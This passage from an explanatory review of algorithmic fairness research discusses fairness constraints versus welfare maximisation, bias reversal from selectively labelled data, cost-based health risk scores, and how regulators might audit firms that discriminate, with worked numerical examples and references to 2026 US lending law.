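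Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that tightening a fairness constraint can reduce the number of favorable decisions in both groups. Their proof concerns support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates cases with a boundary, and they also found the effect in a standard income dataset. The effect can occur only if the total number of favorable decisions can fall. An employer with a fixed number of posts to fill can't give fewer jobs to both groups, though it can fill those posts with worse matches.

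Two economists, Liang and Lu (2024), asked in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* whether imposing a fairness constraint could amount to maximizing a welfare function. They imagine someone who must choose a rule before learning which group she will belong to. Suppose each group is half the population, and 80% of group 1 needs a medical treatment but only 20% of group 0 does. The doctor knows only a patient's group. Each group's well-being is the share of its members who get the right decision, and social welfare is the average of the square roots of the two groups' well-being. The square root gives more weight to an improvement in the worse-off group.

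| Rule | Right decisions, group 1 | Right decisions, group 0 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 80% | 80% | 0.894 |
| Treat a random half of each group | 50% | 50% | 0.707 |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 20% | 0.671 |

Treating only group 1 is best, but it violates equalized odds because sick people in group 1 are always treated and sick people in group 0 never are. Since the doctor knows nothing else about the patients, she must treat the same share q of both groups to satisfy equalized odds. Welfare is then ½[√(0.2 + 0.6q) + √(0.8 − 0.6q)], which is never higher than 0.707. A constraint that allowed a small gap in error rates would still exclude the best rule, because its gap is the largest possible.

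Liang and Lu generalize this to four common constraints, any measure of accuracy and a wide class of welfare functions. For any constrained designer and any welfare-maximizing one, there is a population in which the two choose differently. They may still agree in other populations. For example, if 80% of each group needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both designers.

### The case for constraints

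Liang and Lu conclude only that constraints need "novel justifications," not that they are mistaken. One justification could be based on rights. In Liang and Lu's more general formula, a designer subtracts a penalty for unfairness, and a constraint is an infinite penalty. An infinite penalty suits someone who thinks no gain in output can excuse unequal treatment. Under Rambachan and colleagues' welfare weights, a large enough gain can always outweigh it. But a constraint on group averages is an odd way to protect individuals. In Lipton's example, the hiring rates were almost equal, but this did not help a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience.

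A more practical reason to alter the prediction function is legal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act restricts both decisions based on protected characteristics and neutral practices that cause unjustified disparities. A firm that must reduce a disparity but cannot set separate cutoffs for each group may have to alter the function instead. Lipton and colleagues doubt that this always avoids the legal problem. If the other entries in a file fully reveal sex, a flexible function can reproduce separate cutoffs without receiving sex as an input, and they argue that such a function should be no less legally suspect.

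Constraints can also be easier to check, because a regulator can count hires by group but cannot see a firm's welfare weights. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a complex model. They find that she does better with an audit aimed at the specific problem, such as racial disparities, than with a general summary of how the model works. In their lending data, complex models under targeted audits outperformed simple, fully transparent ones. This is a good argument for measuring disparities, but it does not show that they should be zero.

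Statistical parity is the easiest criterion to check because it requires no data on people's outcomes. Checking equalized odds takes much more data. Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size at which their test can distinguish no gap from a gap of at least 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That size is about 103,000 cases if the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population. The regulator would also need to know how rejected applicants would have performed.

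### Inequality within groups

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness serve the decision-maker. Kasy imagines a company that denies promotion to two Black employees because an algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. In this example, an economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profits. Requiring equalized odds doesn't solve the problem, because an employer with perfect foresight would satisfy it by accepting every profitable candidate and no others, however unequal the results.

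Kasy would judge algorithms by how they affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. Rambachan and colleagues' basic formula accounts only for differences between groups. It gives every member of group 1 the same weight, so the extra places go to those with the highest predicted outcomes, who may already be the best off. The theorem also allows weights that vary with income, so a planner could favor poorer applicants within each group.

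But in the hiring example, the formula still adds up what workers produce, so no choice of weights makes it measure what a job is worth to the person who gets it. The version in the working paper's appendix does measure this, because it counts each applicant's own gain. An employer who adopted that version, however, would have to predict the gain, which performance reviews do not record.

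## When the data are selected, the target is wrong or a firm decides

An employer has no performance reviews for the applicants it rejected. Similarly, the police do not know what the pedestrians they didn't search were carrying. Researchers call this problem *selective labels* because the data include outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Equity irrelevance assumes a random sample, and selective labels violate that assumption. It also assumes that people agree on what to predict and that the planner makes the decisions herself. These assumptions often fail in practice too.

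### What software learns from biased officers

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that selective labels can make software trained on the decisions of biased people reverse their bias, rather than reproduce it as many people assume it must. They call this *bias reversal*.

Suppose a group of Black pedestrians all look the same in police records. Half of them have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 60% chance. Officers can tell the two halves apart by their behavior, which nobody records. Unbiased officers search only people whose risk is above 50%. They find contraband in 60% of their searches, so software trained on those searches estimates a 60% risk for everyone in the group. Biased officers use a lower cutoff for Black pedestrians and search them all. They find contraband in 40% of their searches, so the software's estimate falls to 40%. If the police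 then searched everyone with an estimate above 50%, they would search the whole group if the software had been trained on the unbiased officers' searches, and nobody in it if the software had been trained on the biased officers' searches.

The effect depends on what the software predicts. Programmers sometimes train it to predict the human decision itself, which Rambachan and Roth say is common in hiring software. They may also include people whom officers did not search and assume those people carried nothing. In both cases the software reproduces the bias.

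| Predicted outcome | People in the data | Estimate, unbiased officers | Estimate, biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | Searched | 60% | 40% |
| Officer searches | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Officer searches and finds contraband | Everyone | 30% | 40% |

Bias reversal also occurs when biased people select fewer members of a group. If judges are stricter with Black defendants, the Black defendants they release pose less risk than the white defendants they release. Rambachan and colleagues point out that software would learn this from the court records. Likewise, hiring managers who set a higher bar for Black applicants end up with unusually good Black employees, so the software predicts that the next Black applicant will perform better. If managers had instead favored Black applicants, the same mechanism would hurt them, because the software would predict that they would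 perform worse.

Rambachan and Roth's proof requires the decision-makers to apply a different cutoff to the group and to know something relevant that is missing from the data. If the officers knew only what was in the records, they would search either all or none of the people with the same records, and more bias would not change the estimate. The software's inputs must also include people's race or fully reveal it. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups' predictions may move in either direction.

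The outcome must also be free of bias, which it isn't if officers plant or ignore evidence. This condition often fails in hiring, because the managers who choose employees may also review them. Suppose group 1 faces a higher hiring bar, so its employees are 3 points more productive than its applicants with the same résumés, but reviews understate the employees' productivity by 5 points. Software trained on those reviews would underrate group 1's applicants by 2 points.

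Rambachan and Roth tested the result on New York's stop-and-frisk program, using records of more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They estimated each searched person's risk partly from the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. They then deleted the searches below a risk cutoff, as if the officers had never made them, and trained new prediction functions without the stated reasons. They kept half of the searches each time, but varied the two racial groups' cutoffs so that Black pedestrians made up between 80% and 95% of those remaining. As the simulated bias grew, the functions that predicted contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskiest half, while those that predicted searches placed more there. The effect therefore appears in realistic data, but Rambachan and Roth programmed the simulated officers to discriminate as their theory assumes,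 so the simulation can't show whether real officers do.

The theorem compares software trained on more biased decisions with software trained on less biased ones. It does not show that either is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on that. In the example above, unbiased officers searched half of the group, but software trained on their records would lead the police to search all of it.

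A planner would want to correct the 60% estimate to the true average of 40% whatever weight she gave the group, so selective labels are not a reason to consider equity when making predictions. But she can't find the true average in the records of unbiased officers, so she would need some outcomes for people those officers would not have selected. A lender, for example, could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

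### Predicting cost instead of health

Even with data on everyone, software can predict the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital's system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

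The score predicted medical costs. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients' costs understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of places in the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients scored slightly higher on average than White patients (52nd percentile, against 50th). Their costs were also 12% higher ($8,442 a year, against $7,540), but they had 58% more active illnesses.

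In the five-page article, Rambachan and colleagues suggest two explanations for the choice of cost. It may have been convenient, since cost data were available and no single number measures health. Or hospitals and insurers may want to maximize profits, so that cost is the outcome they care about, while society cares about health. A health system that chose cost for convenience should be glad to hear of the mistake, but one that chose it for profit will keep predicting cost until someone makes it stop.

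Mullainathan, who worked on both papers, favored convenience as the explanation in a talk published by Chicago Booth. He said that private companies, nonprofits and academics had built five or six such algorithms, all with the same flaw, and that it was bad for both business and society. Health systems had asked for the sickest patients, and data scientists had used the insurance claims they were given. His team built a replacement that predicts health, and he expected it to reach 50 million people by the end of that year. Profit seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nonprofits and academics made the same choice.

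The case also complicates the advice to give the learning procedure every available characteristic. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released to imitate the real records. The larger model used 150 predictors. The smaller used 128, all about current health, and left out past costs and demographic information such as race. For every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

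Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from policing. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it improves predictions of arrests and worsens predictions of crime. They prove for a linear model that leaving out a characteristic improves predictions of the outcome of interest if, among otherwise similar people, the characteristic moves the measured outcome and the outcome of interest in opposite directions.

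This is consistent with equity irrelevance. Rambachan and colleagues' planner would convert each predicted cost into a predicted need for care, and with the right conversion the 22 extra predictors could do no harm. A health system that uses predicted costs directly skips this step and may do better with fewer predictors. The reason is again accuracy, since a planner who weights the groups equally would also want to find the sickest patients.

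### Regulating firms that discriminate

Better predictions won't help if the firm making the decisions doesn't share society's aims. In the working paper, Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator who oversees many firms, some of which discriminate. A discriminating firm counts each unit of output from group 1 as less than one unit. The regulator doesn't know which firms discriminate or which résumé entries predict productivity in each firm's jobs. She can only ban firms from using certain characteristics, including group membership, and can't set cutoffs or quotas.

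Suppose she bans the use of group membership, and a discriminating firm counts output from group 1 at half its value. In this invented example, a certificate predicts productivity and playing golf does not, but most golfers belong to group 0. The firm discounts each résumé according to the share of people with that résumé who belong to group 1. If that share is 70%, a productivity of 0.8 is worth 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.52 to the firm.

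| Résumé | Productivity | Share from group 1 | Value to the discriminating firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, golf | 0.8 | 10% | 0.76 |
| Certificate, no golf | 0.8 | 70% | 0.52 |
| No certificate, golf | 0.6 | 20% | 0.54 |
| No certificate, no golf | 0.6 | 80% | 0.36 |

A firm that did not discriminate would hire all certificate holders first. This firm prefers golfers without certificates to certificate holders who don't play golf. If the regulator also bans the firm from considering golf, and the four kinds of résumé are equally common, the firm values certificate holders at 0.64 and everyone else at 0.45, so it ranks applicants as a non-discriminating firm would.

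But a golf resort may have a good reason to ask about golf, and the regulator has to set the same bans for every firm. Allowing more characteristics makes predictions more accurate but also gives discriminating firms more ways to screen out group 1. Rambachan and colleagues call this the *flexibility tradeoff*. They prove that some discrimination always remains if prejudice is strong enough to change how firms rank applicants. They measure discrimination as the share of discriminating firms whose decision rule differs from that of a fair firm with the same beliefs and number of posts.

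An *algorithmic audit*, which requires each firm to disclose its training data, training procedure and decision rule, removes the tradeoff. The regulator can then see that golf predicts performance at the resort but not at the other firm, and set different bans for each. She lets every firm use whatever predicts productivity in its own jobs and bans everything else, including group membership. In the model, discrimination falls to zero. If firms disclose only their decision rules, nothing changes, because the regulator can see that a firm favors golfers but not whether it has a good reason.

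In the Chicago Booth talk, Mullainathan described what a real audit might involve. A regulator could run a million résumés through a firm's software, change men's names to women's and compare the results, which she could never do with a human manager. She could also use the firm's data to train a better algorithm. If the firm's software looked only at which college people attended, the new algorithm would show that the firm could predict performance better without relying on that proxy. For this to work, the law has to make firms store their data. In their 2019 article, Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan's greatest fear is that firms will capture the regulator, since they have a lot of money at stake and the harm is spread across many people.

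### What the audit result assumes

Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator wants only to stop discrimination, and they call this assumption strong. A successful audit makes every firm act as if it gave both groups equal weight. A regulator who gave extra weight to group 1 would want a lower cutoff for it, but she couldn't get one by banning characteristics.

The planner who made her own decisions used group membership both to predict and to set cutoffs, but the audited firms are banned from using it. The ban has no downside in the model because Rambachan and colleagues assume that people with the same relevant characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. The college data showed that this is not always true. When it is false, the flexibility tradeoff returns even with a perfect audit, because banning the use of group membership makes predictions worse,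 while allowing it lets discriminating firms exclude group 1 directly.

The model also assumes that résumés never fully reveal a person's group. If they did, a discriminating firm could get around the ban. This assumption becomes harder to defend as firms collect more data about each applicant.

Another assumption is that the characteristics of less productive workers are more common in group 1. If 80% of certificate holders and only 20% of other applicants belonged to group 1, the discriminating firm would value certificate holders at 0.48 and the others at 0.54. It would therefore hire the less productive applicants first, even if the certificate were the only characteristic it could use. A real regulator could require the firm to hire in the order of its own predictions, but the model's regulator can only ban characteristics.

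The most doubtful assumption is that an audit reveals what truly predicts productivity. Rambachan and colleagues assume that each firm learns what predicts productivity from a large random sample, and that the regulator and the firms hold the same beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity. Real firms have data only on the people they hired, and their own managers write the reviews. Suppose managers understate the productivity of every group 1 employee by 0.1. Among certificate holders, golfers would then have an average review of 0.79 and non-golfers 0.73. An auditor who trusted the reviews would conclude that golf predicts performance and allow the firm to use it. An audit can therefore detect that a firm is ignoring its own data, but detecting bias in those data requires an independent measure of productivity.

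### Regulating predictions or their use

In *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, Joshua Gans (2025) turns the article's argument into advice for regulators. Gans would leave predictions alone and regulate how firms use them, through open decision criteria, audits of disparities and guidelines for group cutoffs. A firm would then have to justify its cutoffs publicly instead of calling its algorithm fair by design. This goes beyond the audit model, in which the regulator bans the use of group membership and cannot influence cutoffs. Gans also writes that unconstrained predictions with group cutoffs improve accuracy by 5% to 30% in practice, and that loan officers override constrained algorithms more often, but cites no studies for either claim.

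Gans thinks this approach fits American discrimination law better than fairness constraints do, but group cutoffs are hard to reconcile with the law as of late 2026. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests. In lending, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It limits credit programs designed for particular groups and ends the bureau's recognition of disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disproportionately harm a group, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026). Courts may not accept this reading of the act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Choosing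 a better outcome to predict is legally safer than group cutoffs, since *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a California Law Review article, argues that reconsidering how to define the problem is not discrimination. The audit model's ban on using group membership also fits current law. But the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), so a lender faces less pressure to show that a characteristic like golf predicts repayment.
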